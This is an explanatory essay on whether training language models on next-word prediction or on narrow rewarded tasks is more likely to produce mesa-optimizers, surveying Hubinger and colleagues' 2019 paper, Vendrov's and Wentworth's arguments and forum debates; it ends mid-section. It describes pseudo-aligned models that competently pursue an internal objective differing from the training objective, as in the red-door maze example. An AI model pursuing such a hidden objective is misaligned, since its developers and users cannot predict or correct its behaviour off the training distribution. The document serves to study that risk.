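# Does next-word prediction select for mesa-optimizers? Generic training tasks and general internal search

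## Background: training objectives, internal search and mesa-optimizers

A mesa-optimizer is a trained machine-learning model that itself searches for outputs or plans that score well on some objective represented inside it. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced the term, using *mesa* as the opposite of *meta* because the optimization happens one level below the training process. AI safety researchers worry about such models because the internal objective can differ from the training objective, and the model may then competently pursue the wrong thing.

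Developers first train language models to predict the next word of a very large and varied body of text, and often train them afterwards on narrower tasks such as solving maths problems. People who study mesa-optimizers disagree about which kind of training is more likely to produce one. The disagreement is partly about what training selects for and partly about what counts as search.

### How training selects a model

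A neural network turns an input into an output using a long list of numbers, its parameters. GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion of them. To set the parameters, developers write an objective, which scores how well the network does on training examples, and run an algorithm that adjusts the parameters to improve the score. The algorithm is usually some form of gradient descent, which works out whether raising or lowering each parameter slightly would improve the score. It adjusts all the parameters a little in those directions and repeats with new examples, ending at one of the many possible settings of the parameters.

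Many other settings of the network's parameters would have scored just as well in training. Evan Hubinger said in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP that a model that pursues an internal objective and a model that runs on heuristics (learned rules that map a situation to an output without comparing alternatives) can behave identically on every training example and then differently on new ones. Both would get the same training score, so which one training produces depends on inductive bias, the tendency of a given network design and training algorithm to reach some solutions, such as simple ones, more readily than others.

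A task "selects for" search only if search scores at least as well as the alternatives, the inductive bias favours it, and gradient descent can reach it. Hubinger and colleagues call the last condition reachability. Gradient descent moves by small improvements, so it needs a path to the searching network along which performance rises more or less steadily, and a partly built search algorithm may not improve performance at all.

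### Base optimizers, mesa-optimizers and the red door

Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimizer if it internally searches through a space of possible outputs, policies or plans for those that score high on an objective "explicitly represented within the system". Whether a system meets this definition depends only on its internal structure. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in the bottle, but it is not an optimizer because its designer did the searching and the cap itself runs no search. Hubinger and colleagues say that image classifiers generally aren't optimizers either.

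A training algorithm is an optimizer because it searches through possible parameters. "Risks from Learned Optimization" calls it the base optimizer and its criterion the base objective. If the model it finds is also an optimizer, that model is a mesa-optimizer, and the criterion by which it chooses among its own outputs is the mesa-objective. The mesa-objective is whatever criterion happened to produce good performance during training, rather than one a programmer specified. The term "mesa-optimizer" refers to the network itself, when the algorithm it implements is a search, and not to a small agent inside the network.

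They compare training to evolution, which selected organisms for reproductive fitness and in doing so produced human brains that plan for ends of their own. The essay *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* gives the example of a monk who swears celibacy using a brain that evolution shaped to promote reproduction. What a system computes is a separate question from what a process selected it for.

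A toy case shows how the two objectives can come apart. Suppose developers train an agent to navigate mazes, and every door in the training mazes happens to be red. The base objective is

$$O_{\text{base}} = 1 \text{ if the agent reaches a door, } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

In those mazes, it gives exactly the same scores as

$$O_{\text{alt}} = 1 \text{ if the agent reaches something red, } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

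If we then put the agent in mazes with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, it may go to the blue doors, go just as reliably to the red objects, or get lost. If it goes to the red objects, Hubinger and colleagues call it pseudo-aligned. We can't predict from the training scores which it will do.

The example does not show that the agent searches internally, because an agent with only a learned habit of heading for red would make the same mistake. A searching agent, though, could work out a route to the red object through a maze unlike any it had met before.

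### Three training objectives

Next-word prediction scores a model on text that already exists. The model takes in the text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and at each position assigns a probability to every possible next token. Writing $x_1, \dots, x_T$ for the tokens of a document and $\theta$ for the parameters, training minimises

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}).$$

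A token the model gave a probability of 1/2 adds 0.69 to the sum, and a token it gave a probability of 1/100 adds 4.6. The conditional probabilities multiply to give the probability of the whole document, so minimising the sum also maximises the document's probability. Each prediction takes one forward pass, a single run through the network's fixed number of layers, so a hard token gets no more layers than an easy one.

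Next-word prediction is the leading example of a generic task, meaning a training task whose examples span many domains and so call for many different skills. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) trained GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor, on slightly over 8 million documents from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and other users had voted up. They chose this collection to get demonstrations of tasks in as many domains as possible. Its task diversity, the number and variety of distinct tasks in the training data, is high, though nobody labels the tasks or marks where each one begins and ends.

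A domain-specific objective scores one kind of work. For worded maths problems a standard source is GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school problems that Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. The usual solution to one takes between two and eight calculations, according to *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022). Training here is reinforcement learning: the model writes an answer, a program gives the answer a number called the reward, and the training algorithm makes highly rewarded answers more probable. For a problem $x$ with correct answer $a$, and with $y$ for the text that the model writes, *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (2025) puts the goal as

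$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,a)} \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)} \big[\, r(y,a) \,\big],$$

where in the simplest case $r(y,a)$ is 1 if the final answer in $y$ matches $a$, and 0 otherwise. The two averages run over problems and over the answers that the model might write to each.

*Open-Reasoner-Zero* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used just this reward on about 129,000 maths and reasoning problems. It left out proofs, which are hard to mark with a program that only compares final answers. The model may write out its reasoning before it answers (chain of thought), but the reward depends only on the final answer, so a muddled derivation that ends in the right number still scores 1. *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning* (2026) adds a tenth of a point to this reward for setting the answer out in the requested format. *Tulu 3* (2024), which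 named the method "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards", subtracts a penalty when the model drifts from its starting point.

No program can check a news summary in this way, so the reward has to come from people. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, showed labellers four candidate summaries of an article, from a dataset of CNN and Daily Mail stories, and asked which was best. They then trained a second network, the reward model, to predict the choices, and used its output as the reward. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, did the same with pairs. Their reward model $r$ minimises

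$$-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_{\text{preferred}}) - r(x, y_{\text{other}})\big)\big],$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which converts the difference between two scores into a probability that a person prefers the first summary. (They trained on Reddit posts and only tested on news, so Ziegler and colleagues supply the more direct case of rewarded news summaries.) In both projects the summarising model then maximises

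$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)},$$

where $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_0$ is the model it started as, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for drifting. A summary that has become ten times as probable as it was at the start loses $2.3\beta$. Stiennon and colleagues give two purposes for the penalty. It discourages the model from collapsing onto a single kind of output, and it keeps the summaries close to those on which the reward model trained, where its scores mean something.

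The objectives differ in subject matter and in what they score. Next-word prediction scores the model's prediction of each token in text someone else wrote, while each of the two rewards gives a single score to a complete text the model wrote.

### A train problem on the web

A homework site might print the question "A train leaves York at 2:00 and travels at 60 miles an hour. How far has it gone by 4:30?" with this solution underneath: "From 2:00 to 4:30 is 2.5 hours. 2.5 × 60 = 150. The answer is 150 miles."

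This page contributes a few dozen terms to the very long sum that next-word training minimizes. Most of them concern wording, and some are for words that no amount of computation could reliably predict, such as the train leaving from York rather than Leeds. But the term for the token "150" is small only if the model gave 150 a high probability, and multiplying 2.5 by 60 is a reliable way to do that. Keeping only the terms that belong to the solution, for this page and thousands of similar ones, would produce an ordinary training set for worded maths problems.

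Radford and colleagues made the general version of this argument. They observed that supervised training on a task uses the same objective as next-word prediction, "only evaluated on a subset of the sequence", so a model that reached the lowest possible loss on all the text would also have the lowest possible loss on the maths. They called the setting slightly toy. The argument is about a perfect minimum and doesn't show that real training gets near it. In their preliminary experiments, large models did learn several tasks this way, but much more slowly than under explicit supervision.

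Summaries appear on the web too. The Reddit dataset that Stiennon and colleagues used contains about 3 million posts with their authors' summaries. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) gives the example of a text that reaches the words "In summary", where a model has to summarise what came before to predict what follows. A news report that ends with a two-line digest would give a model the same practice.

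In these examples, the generic task thus includes the specific ones as small parts, but it gives them less weight. In the rewarded version of the train problem, the whole reward depends on the 150, whereas in next-word training the 150 is one token among billions. Web pages may also state a problem and its final answer but omit the derivation, as *General Intelligence Requires Reward-based Pretraining* (2025) points out. If a page prints "150 miles" straight after the question, the predictor has to reach the answer without any written working, while a model in reward training can write the working itself.

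### Two senses of search

The definition of a mesa-optimizer depends on the word "search", which not everyone who argues about mesa-optimizers uses in the same way. Hubinger and colleagues conceded that "optimizer" has no general and precise definition, which makes it hard to judge whether a given model is one.

Ivan Vendrov (2022), in *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, uses "search" narrowly, for a process that evaluates a number of candidates before returning the best one. The more candidates it evaluates, the more search-like it is. John Wentworth, replying in the comments, uses the word more broadly, for a procedure that takes in a problem or objective from a wide class and returns a plan that solves the problem or scores well on the objective. This broader definition doesn't specify how the procedure finds the plan, but it does require the search to be retargetable,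 meaning that the same machinery can take many different goals as input.

Four familiar mechanisms illustrate these distinctions. The least familiar, A*, is a route-finding algorithm. It repeatedly extends the partial route with the smallest sum of distance so far and estimated distance remaining.

| Mechanism | Narrow sense (compares candidates) | Broad sense (many possible goals in, a plan out) |
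|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | No: it retrieves a stored answer | No, if it covers only a few problems |
| Thermostat | No: one reading, one response | No: the only goal it accepts is a temperature |
| A* | Yes: it weighs many partial routes | Yes: it accepts any destination on the map |
| Gradient descent | Yes: it tries a long series of points | Yes: it accepts a very wide range of objectives |

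Another commenter objected that Wentworth's definition would include lookup tables, along with every other way of solving a problem. Wentworth answered that it excludes methods specific to a small number of problems. That rules out any realistic table but leaves the boundary vague, since a table large enough to cover a wide class of goals would still satisfy the definition as worded.

A thermostat has a goal. Abram Demski's *Selection vs Control* (2019) notes that a real thermostat explicitly represents its target temperature and acts to reach it. Demski classes it as a controller, which gets one path through the world and corrects itself along the way, whereas a selection system can try out options and keep the best. The 2019 definition of an optimizer covers only selection. Demski doubted that it should be this narrow, because a powerful controller might do considerable harm without ever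 comparing two plans.

Even gradient descent can be more or less search-like. Vendrov would not call a network very search-like if it ran five steps of gradient descent internally and then acted, because most of the optimization would have happened in setting up the starting point.

The two senses of "search" classify all four mechanisms the same way. They differ on procedures that find good answers to many problems while examining few alternatives, and human planning is the important case. Wentworth holds that people tackle hard problems mostly by thinking about subproblems, abstractions and analogies, and he counts this as an advanced kind of search. Vendrov replied that a person directly evaluates perhaps a few dozen possibilities, where A* or gradient descent might evaluate millions, and called human reasoning "not very search-like". A network that planned the way people do would be a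 clear case of search for Wentworth and a marginal one for Vendrov. Some of their disagreement about what gradient descent produces is therefore about what the word "search" means.

The evidence an experimenter should look for also depends on the sense of search. Evidence for the narrow sense would be alternatives that the network represents, scores and discards, while evidence for the broad sense would be machinery that works toward a new goal when the experimenter replaces the old one. *Searching for Search* (2022) warns that a network might search over the constraints on a problem, such as the threats on a chessboard, without ever representing a complete candidate solution, so an experimenter who looked only for candidates would miss it. In either sense, *internal* search means search in the network's own computation. If a model lists three routes in its chain of thought and picks the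 shortest, it has searched in its written output, but this doesn't show whether its layers also searched.

### From mazes to text

Hubinger and colleagues wrote mainly about reinforcement learning. Their examples are agents that run mazes or play Go and chess, though they allowed that mesa-optimizers could appear in other kinds of machine learning. GPT-3 raised the question for language models, since it was trained only to predict the next token and could still write passable fiction. Contributors to the forum LessWrong were soon arguing over whether such a model would lower its loss by developing look-ahead, an internal representation of later words or moves that affects the present output. For instance, a model can predict a line of verse more easily if it has already worked out the rhyme.

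The question is whether training on a generic task, especially next-word prediction, is more likely to produce a mesa-optimizer than training on a domain-specific objective. Many language models now go through both kinds of training in turn, so in practice the question is often which stage selects more strongly for search.

There are four main views. The first, which derives from the 2019 paper, is that varied training selects for general search, because one procedure for working out each new case is more compact than separate rules for all of them. Vendrov's view is that such training selects for heuristics, because generating candidates and discarding most of them is a poor use of the fixed amount of computation a network has for each prediction. *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (2023) proposes that next-word prediction selects for learning from the prompt, meaning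 that the forward pass comes to contain an optimization procedure that fits a temporary model to the text so far. This would help explain in-context learning, in which a model improves at a task using examples or instructions in its prompt while its parameters stay fixed. The fourth view is that narrow rewards do more to produce search, because rewarding a model only for reaching the right result favors comparing ways to get there more than training it to predict text whose writer has already chosen one.

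## The case that varied tasks select for general search

For some tasks, such as tic-tac-toe, a few simple rules are enough to play perfectly, so a model that has learned them wouldn't perform any better by also learning to search. Hubinger and colleagues use tic-tac-toe as their example of a task that won't produce a mesa-optimizer, and they argue that training selects more strongly for mesa-optimizers as its situations become more varied. Little of this reasoning depends on training by reward, and Hubinger has since applied it to language models.

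### Optimizing in training or at run time

The argument starts from the hypothesis that reaching a given level of performance takes some minimum amount of optimization, wherever that optimization happens. Hubinger and colleagues measure optimization in bits, each of which halves the set of remaining possibilities. Picking one policy (a rule for what to do in each situation) out of 1,024 takes ten bits. A process that stops after six bits leaves sixteen policies with no basis for choosing among them, and the worst may be bad.

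Training can supply these bits by selecting among parameter settings, in which case the finished network just applies learned heuristics. Or the network can supply them itself by selecting among actions in each situation it meets. In 2019 developers typically used far more computation to train a network than to run it. The paper accepts that this favoured supplying the bits through training, and that most networks therefore relied on finely tuned heuristics.

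Go, chess and shogi were the exceptions. The best programs for them combined learned heuristics with a hand-coded tree search, which explores possible moves and replies. Hubinger and colleagues suspected that, given realistic limits on computation, a network trained to play chess well without a hand-coded search would have to develop something like a tree search of its own.

These games branch so quickly that most positions a player meets are new. A heuristic has to give good results in every position where it applies, while a search only has to find a good move in the current position. Training can repair a bad heuristic only after the network has used it, whereas a network that searches can adapt to a strange position as soon as it meets one. The paper compares this difference to the one between plants and animals. Evolution tuned plants' behaviour directly, with its optimization spread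 over all the circumstances a plant might meet, so their behaviour stayed simple. An animal with a nervous system can do some of the optimizing itself as circumstances arise.

### A model of the trade-off

The paper turns this into a small model. Suppose an environment contains $N$ kinds of instance, each of which needs a completely different policy. Training has a total of $P$ bits of optimization to spend, roughly in proportion to the number of training steps. Let $x$ be the number of bits that the trained network applies to each instance at run time, and let $f(x)$ be the number of bits that training must spend to get a network capable of this. The remaining $P - f(x)$ bits go into tuning the network's habits, and the $N$ kinds of instance have to share them. Run-time search is different because all $x$ bits go to whichever instance the network is facing. Each instance therefore receives

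$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x,$$

and the model assumes that training settles on the $x$ that makes this total largest, subject to $f(x) \le P$.

Setting the derivative to zero gives $-f'(x)/N + 1 = 0$, or

$$f'(x) = N.$$

(This is a maximum if each further bit of search takes more training bits than the last.) The left side is the number of training bits needed to add one more bit of run-time search. If those bits went to tuning instead, each instance would get only $f'(x)/N$ of them. So more search is worth adding as long as the next bit takes fewer than $N$ training bits, and greater variety raises that limit.

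Hubinger and colleagues leave $f$ unspecified. If, for illustration, $f(x) = x^2$ and $P = 10{,}000$, the condition becomes $2x = N$, so $x = N/2$ until the budget runs out at $x = 100$.

| Kinds of instance, $N$ | Run-time search, $x$ | Tuning per instance | Total per instance | Total if training bought no search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 4,999.5 | 5,000.5 | 5,000 |
| 100 | 50 | 75 | 125 | 100 |
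| 1,000 | 100 (the limit) | 0 | 100 | 10 |

With two kinds of instance, search supplies a negligible share of the bits. With a hundred, it supplies 50 of the 125 bits. With a thousand, the formula gives $x = 500$, which would require 250,000 bits. That exceeds the budget, so the whole budget goes to search, and search supplies all the bits. In this example, search first uses the whole budget at $N = 200$.

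The budget $P$ does not appear in the condition $f'(x) = N$. If we double the budget to 20,000 while $N$ stays at 100, $x$ stays at 50 and all the extra effort goes into tuning, which rises from 75 bits per instance to 175. So the model gives no reason to think that longer training on the same mix of tasks produces more search, unless the budget was already the constraint. At $N = 1{,}000$ it is, and doubling the budget raises $x$ to about 141. Hubinger said in his AXRP interview (2021) that more training computation makes mesa-optimizers more likely, but his reason was the compression argument discussed below. He expects long training to settle on simpler networks among those that fit the data, and he expects networks that search to be simple.

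The smooth rise in $x$ also depends on the choice of $f$. If half a search algorithm is useless, even a little search takes many bits. If the illustration requires a fixed 2,500 extra bits for any $x$ above zero, the best choice is no search until $N$ passes 100, when $x$ jumps from 0 to 50. Gradient descent might never make such a jump, even where it would improve performance.

### How far the model fits text

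Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with "many questionable simplifying assumptions", and several of them look worse for text than for games.

Next-word prediction most clearly violates the assumption that each instance needs a completely distinct policy. A recipe and a court judgment share their grammar, most of their spelling and many facts about the world, so tuning that helps with one also helps with the other. Suppose we change the model so that a tenth of the tuning effort goes into knowledge that every instance can use in full, and only the rest is divided among instances. With $N = 1{,}000$ and the same $f$ and $P$, the best $x$ falls from 100 to about 5, while tuning gives each instance about 1,000 bits. More variety would not raise the best $x$ above 5, because extra effort spent on search would reduce the shared tuning, which helps every instance in full however many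 there are.

But a network can finish learning what the cases share. Once it has learned to spell, more effort on spelling doesn't improve its predictions, so the rest of the budget has to go to things that differ between cases, and $N$ matters again. How strongly the model applies to text therefore depends on how much is left to predict after a network has learned what texts have in common, and on how much those remaining things differ from each other.

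It is also not obvious what $N$ counts. One environment might have the same broad features everywhere but random details, while another might fall into two very different groups of similar members. The paper says it is unclear which has the larger $N$, and suggests choosing one level of description and asking what happens as variety changes at that level. For web text, the level could be subjects, documents or single predictions, which would put $N$ anywhere from perhaps hundreds to trillions.

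Readers of the version on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, objected most sharply to the assumption that $f$ doesn't depend on $N$. The paper's justification is that optimization is a general algorithm that looks much the same wherever it runs. One commenter called this "blatantly false", because an efficient search has to contain knowledge of its domain or it wastes effort on options that training could have ruled out. For instance, finding the longest path through a network of points is hard in general but easy if the connections never loop back, though only for a method that exploits the absence of loops.

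A coauthor replied that the resources needed for search certainly vary between environments, but that he expected environments to differ mostly in how much optimization they need. The authors softened the claim to say that $f$ is "relatively independent" of the environment. The commenter had the opposite intuition "quite strongly", and the exchange ended there.

If the optimization power needed to produce search grew in direct proportion to variety in this model, say $f = N x^2$, the condition would become $2Nx = N$. Then $x$ would always be one half, and variety would make no difference to the amount of search. The argument works only if the optimization power needed to produce a general search grows more slowly than the number of tasks the search has to cover. The 2019 paper gives little reason to believe this beyond the remark about optimization being a general algorithm, though Wentworth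 later gave a better one.

The same commenter doubted that search is ever necessary in practice. He thought a very large bundle of heuristics could play chess arbitrarily well, given enough parameters and training. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, offered a partial test, since its network can choose moves with the hand-written tree search switched off. An author replied that without the tree search it plays at about the level of an International Master, which is very good but not superhuman, and that the network might still be searching internally.

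Another participant invented a game to show that heuristics can't always replace search. Players take turns adding an A or a B to a string, and after each turn the string is replaced by its SHA-256 hash, a scrambled code that can't practically be predicted without computing it. After ten turns, the first player wins if the hash's first binary digit is 1. Players can't tell from the current string which letter is better, so unless they have a giant table of memorised results, they can only try out the possible sequences. The first commenter granted the point and limited his claim to "realistic" tasks, a term he couldn't define.

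Ordinary text is quite different from the hash game because its sentences contain many hints about how they will end. A predictor that uses only these hints can do well on most text. Exceptions include the answer to a puzzle printed straight after the question, where the surface of the text provides few hints.

The run-time term also has a ceiling. According to the paper, $x$ can't exceed what the network's computation allows, and a language model has a fixed number of layers for each prediction. If the ceiling in the worked example were 10 bits, search would supply 10 of about 20 bits at $N = 1{,}000$ and could never supply more. Vendrov argues for heuristics largely on the grounds that this ceiling is low.

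### One maze solver or a list of turns

A second argument in the 2019 paper concerns the length of a network's description and does not involve dividing a budget. Training algorithms tend to favour simpler solutions, and a search can be a very short description of very complicated behaviour.

For a maze with 500 junctions between the entrance and the exit, a list of the correct turns has 500 entries and is useless in any other maze. A program of perhaps twenty lines can solve every maze by trying each passage, remembering where it has been and backing out of dead ends. Hubinger and colleagues point out that if training favours short descriptions strongly enough, it might find the general solver even when the training data contain only one maze.

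The single-maze case has no variety, so the pressure towards search comes entirely from how complicated the right behaviour is. A narrow task with long, intricate solutions could therefore favour search as much as a broad one does, and worded maths problems might qualify. Variety helps because it is one way to make the required behaviour complicated, but the varied cases must also have something in common. Chess has an enormous number of positions, for example, but exploring promising moves is a good strategy in all of them. The paper's contrasting example is a classifier trained on random noise, where there is nothing to compress however many examples the classifier sees.

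In the AXRP interview, Hubinger compared a search with a lookup table that behaves identically. The table is quick to use but enormous, because it has to store every result. The search is short to describe but slow, because it has to generate and compare options each time. Which one training selects depends on whether it penalises description length or running time. Hubinger and colleagues hold that the first penalty favours mesa-optimizers and the second works against them.

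The argument needs more certainty than we have that gradient descent favours models with short descriptions. Hubinger cited theoretical work connecting the functions that networks tend to implement with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given result, but said he had no strong results showing that search is simple in the relevant sense. The comparison with evolution is also weak here, as the 2019 paper acknowledges, because evolution had to compress its specification of the human brain to fit the limited capacity of DNA, while gradient descent sets each parameter directly.

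John Wentworth gave a mechanism for the preference in *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It* (johnswentworth, 2022). He reasoned that a policy that needs fewer parameters leaves more of them free to vary, so more parameter settings implement it and training is more likely to land on one. The effect could be very large. In a toy network of 1,000 on-off parameters, a policy that fixes 100 of them has $2^{900}$ settings and a policy that fixes 200 has $2^{800}$, so the first has $2^{100}$ times as many.

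Vendrov disputed this in the comments. As he understands it, networks generalise because of weight decay, a term in training that pushes parameters towards small values, and small values aren't the same as a short program. He added that if most of GPT-3's parameters were free, engineers should be able to compress such a model to a tenth or a hundredth of its size, but in practice they reached only about half its size before performance dropped dramatically.

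Lucius Bushnaq, another commenter, thought that half was already a lot, because if half of the directions in which the parameters can move make no difference, the set of good settings is huge. Free directions also don't have to line up with individual parameters, so one can't always turn them into parameters to delete. He also had some unfinished mathematics suggesting that small parameter values and simple descriptions go together after all, and Vendrov said that a proof of this would change his mind.

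The evidence from shrinking models counts against the idea that a language model as a whole is a short program, but it doesn't settle much about search either way. A model of the web has to store an immense number of names, dates and phrases, and these would be hard to compress even if the part of the network that works things out were tiny.

### Text written by people who plan

Hubinger and colleagues give another reason to expect search, which applies more directly to next-word prediction than to chess. People plan, so a system that predicts people has to account for planning, and they suggest that a system able to reason about optimization could probably use the same machinery to optimize.

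A forum post might begin, "I'm in meetings until five and the ice cream will melt if I leave it in the car, so". Knowing which words often follow "so" helps a little in predicting the rest, but working out what a sensible person would do about the ice cream helps more. The paper adds that modelling people may improve predictions even when the text doesn't mention any, as long as people wrote it. For example, the next line of a proof depends on what the mathematician was trying to show.

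In the forum discussion, one participant complained that the paper conflated two ideas. The first is that a network learns that people optimize, as it might learn any fact about the world, and could then use this knowledge for other purposes. The second is that the network itself comes to reason as a person does, with something like a person's goals, because that is a good way to approximate what people write. The participant thought the second idea probably didn't apply to most training objectives, but became more plausible the closer a task was to something distinctly human, such as judging a criminal case or writing fiction. He still called it "a pretty speculative argument". Web text includes court judgments and a great deal of fiction, so if the second idea applies to any training objective, it should apply to next-word prediction on web text.

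Another objection was that a network that works out a person's plan in order to predict them contains an optimizer but isn't one, because it uses the plan as evidence about the next word and outputs a prediction. An author answered that machinery inside the network is available for other purposes, so the network could use one optimizer both to predict and to choose. That seems possible. But training on next-word prediction rewards only the predicting, and the argument is missing a reason why the network would use its planner for anything else.

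If varied tasks and tasks that involve people both encourage mesa-optimizers, narrow tasks without people should discourage them. Hubinger and colleagues draw this conclusion and mention the option of building many AI services, each with a restricted job, instead of one general system. Hubinger described a stricter version, called "STEM AI", on AXRP. Developers would confine a system to subjects like protein folding, physics and chemistry, where there are no people or other optimizers to model. He thought such systems might achieve a lot but would be little use for running a company or other work that depends on understanding people.

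By this standard, the two domain-specific objectives in the background section differ considerably. The reward for correct answers to maths problems depends on arithmetic and hardly at all on the people in the problems. The reward for news summaries is a prediction of what human labellers prefer, so a summariser that models its readers well will score higher. The human-modelling argument would therefore place rewarded summaries closer to next-word prediction than to rewarded maths.

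### Wentworth's general-purpose search

Both the budget model and the compression argument have trouble accounting for the resources that general search needs. Searching through every possible plan is infeasible for most real problems, and the heuristics that make search feasible seem to be specific to particular subjects. Distance on a map, for example, helps with finding a route but not with moderating an online debate. If each new kind of problem needed its own heuristics, general search would be no more compact than a collection of specialized methods.

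Wentworth answers that people manage it, citing a colleague whose recent jobs included building a prototype of an office, finding housing for thirteen people at two days' notice, and shipping books abroad in time for Christmas. The colleague did most of these jobs only once, so he can't have learned a separate set of heuristics for each.

One explanation is that there are general methods for *producing* heuristics. The best understood is problem relaxation, which ignores most of a problem's constraints, solves the easier problem, and uses that solution to guide work on the full one. In a maze, for example, the shortest route to the exit would be a straight line if there were no walls. The length of that line is a rough estimate of the distance remaining, and a search that explores the passages with the smallest estimates first will usually waste less time. Wentworth describes a planner with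 a full calendar who uses the same method to schedule a shopping trip, without listing and scoring complete trips. The planner first looks for a free hour, ignoring everything else, and then picks a shop near wherever they will be at that time. They then move the trip to the end of the day because the frozen food has to go straight home.

This bears on whether $f$ grows with $N$. A network that could generate heuristics by relaxation would not have to store a new set for each kind of problem, so the amount it stores would grow slowly as it covered more kinds. Wentworth adds that heuristics often depend on the environment much more than on the goal. Someone short of time can use "find the free hour first" to plan a holiday or a trip to the cinema as well as the shopping. A network could learn such a heuristic once and use it for all of these tasks.

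He then argues that a network facing many kinds of problem needs to be general to do well, and that the preference for compact solutions will tend to make it rely on a few general parts instead of many specialised ones. A general search method and a general way of making heuristics for it are examples of such parts.

The argument for retargetable search, meaning search that takes its goal as an input, comes from recursion, where a procedure calls itself. To find a route from Los Angeles to Seattle, it helps to first find one from Los Angeles to Sacramento, which is another route-finding problem. A procedure that accepts any start and destination can call itself to solve this smaller problem, but if Seattle were built in as the destination, the network would need extra machinery for every intermediate stop. Wentworth concludes that training should favour retargetable search over search with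 one fixed goal. Hubinger had described something similar in an AXRP interview, when he was asked whether a person who plans to play Go, and then plans moves in the game, has one optimizer inside another. He thought not, since the person is probably using the same machinery for both with different objectives.

Several readers doubted that all of this amounts to search. Leon Lang asked whether solving each subproblem still means trying candidates. Wentworth agreed that it might, but said most of the work is in breaking a large problem into small ones. Simple arithmetic supports this, since a plan made of ten choices with ten options each has ten billion complete versions, but only a hundred options to check if each choice can be made separately.

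Oliver Sourbut objected that Wentworth's definition seems to cover the standard formula for fitting a line to data, which accepts any problem of a wide class and returns the best answer without weighing alternatives. Sourbut would call this formula a powerful heuristic rather than a search. If he is right, compactness and task variety may well favour general parts, but some of those parts will be formulas, not searches, and we can't predict from the argument which kind a network will learn.

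Vendrov, who had argued shortly before that gradient descent doesn't select for search, found part of the essay persuasive. He accepted that general methods for making heuristics are a strong reason to expect something like A* inside trained networks, and added the point to his own post as a caveat. He didn't accept the recursion argument for present language models, which are transformers and pass information once through a fixed series of layers. He thought recursion would favour search only in recurrent networks, which run the same layers repeatedly. The compression argument supports this distinction, because a recurrent network can store a search procedure once and call it many times. Within one forward pass, a transformer would need another copy of the procedure in later layers for each further call, which would remove most of the saving in parameters.

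### Language models and unfamiliar cases

A reader of the forum version of the 2019 paper asked for a note that a predictor trained on varied enough data might also become a mesa-optimizer, because people who build such systems could easily miss this possibility.

In a later discussion of GPT-3 on the same forum, a commenter saw no reason why a learning process inside a text predictor should be less like an agent than one inside a system trained by reward. Hubinger agreed with the general idea, replying that language modelling "ticks all of the boxes necessary to produce mesa-optimizers". He didn't list the criteria, but going by the paper they would include varied instances, complicated behaviour with common underlying features, and human authors.

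He was more reserved in the AXRP interview. He said that language has few hard and fast rules, and that a model could do well by generating several possible continuations and evaluating them. People do this when they look for the right word, so a model that imitated how people produce text would be searching at least some of the time. He did not think mesa-optimizers were unlikely in language models, but he thought they were "probably less likely" there than in systems trained by reinforcement learning, which act over many steps and can benefit from making a plan and carrying it out.

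Hubinger, whose 2019 paper is the main source of the variety argument, leans toward thinking that reward training is more likely than next-word prediction to produce a mesa-optimizer. This is consistent with the argument, which compares varied tasks with narrow ones, not predicting text with acting for reward. Someone could accept every step of it and still expect more search from reward training, particularly if the rewarded tasks were also varied.

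Hubinger's description of a model weighing continuations also doesn't quite fit the training objective, which requires the model to assign probabilities to words rather than choose one. Search would be more useful for working out what the writer is trying to say, when the answer affects many words at once.

Variety is most closely linked to search when cases are new. Thane Ruthenis commented that Wentworth's essay had left out a direct pressure towards generality. Agents in the real world keep meeting situations they can't have memorised a response to, and developers create the same condition when they train models on examples that don't repeat. Wentworth called the point "very good and important". A network that sees each document about once can't lower its loss much by remembering documents, so it has to rely on methods that also work on new ones.

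Predicting the next web page requires only modest generalization, since the page usually resembles some earlier ones. A harder case came up in the exchange that followed Hubinger's remark about boxes. His co-author Vladimir Mikulik had doubted that anything worth calling learning could happen in a single step. Hubinger maintained that good language modelling requires a model to learn from the prompt what the writer is trying to do. In *All of Vlad Mikulik's Comments + Replies*, Mikulik conceded that he hadn't thought deeply enough about language modelling, and imagined giving a future model some new mathematical definitions and asking it for original proofs. Heuristics tuned on old definitions might be no use for this, but a search over possible steps could start from the new definitions and look for a proof of a theorem no one had written about.

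As one commenter on the 2019 paper pointed out, a search generalises in this way only if the network can determine what its options are, where each would lead and how good the result would be. In mathematics, the rules of inference define which steps are allowed and what follows from them, and a finished proof is comparatively easy to recognise. A network searching for the next sentence of a stranger's letter would have to estimate all three using the same learned heuristics that the search was supposed to improve on.

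## The case that next-word prediction selects for heuristics instead

A network that needs heuristics to find and judge its options could instead use heuristics to predict the next word directly. Several people expect language models to do this. Some of their arguments are about the computation available to a network and others are about the nature of text, so you can accept some and reject others.

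### Search within a fixed budget

The compression argument favours search because a search procedure has a short description. In *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, Vendrov objects that description length doesn't measure how much computation a program needs. His extreme example is bogosort, which sorts a list by shuffling it at random until it is in order. Bogosort is probably the shortest sorting program, but it needs an average of 3.6 million shuffles to sort ten names and more than two billion billion to sort twenty.

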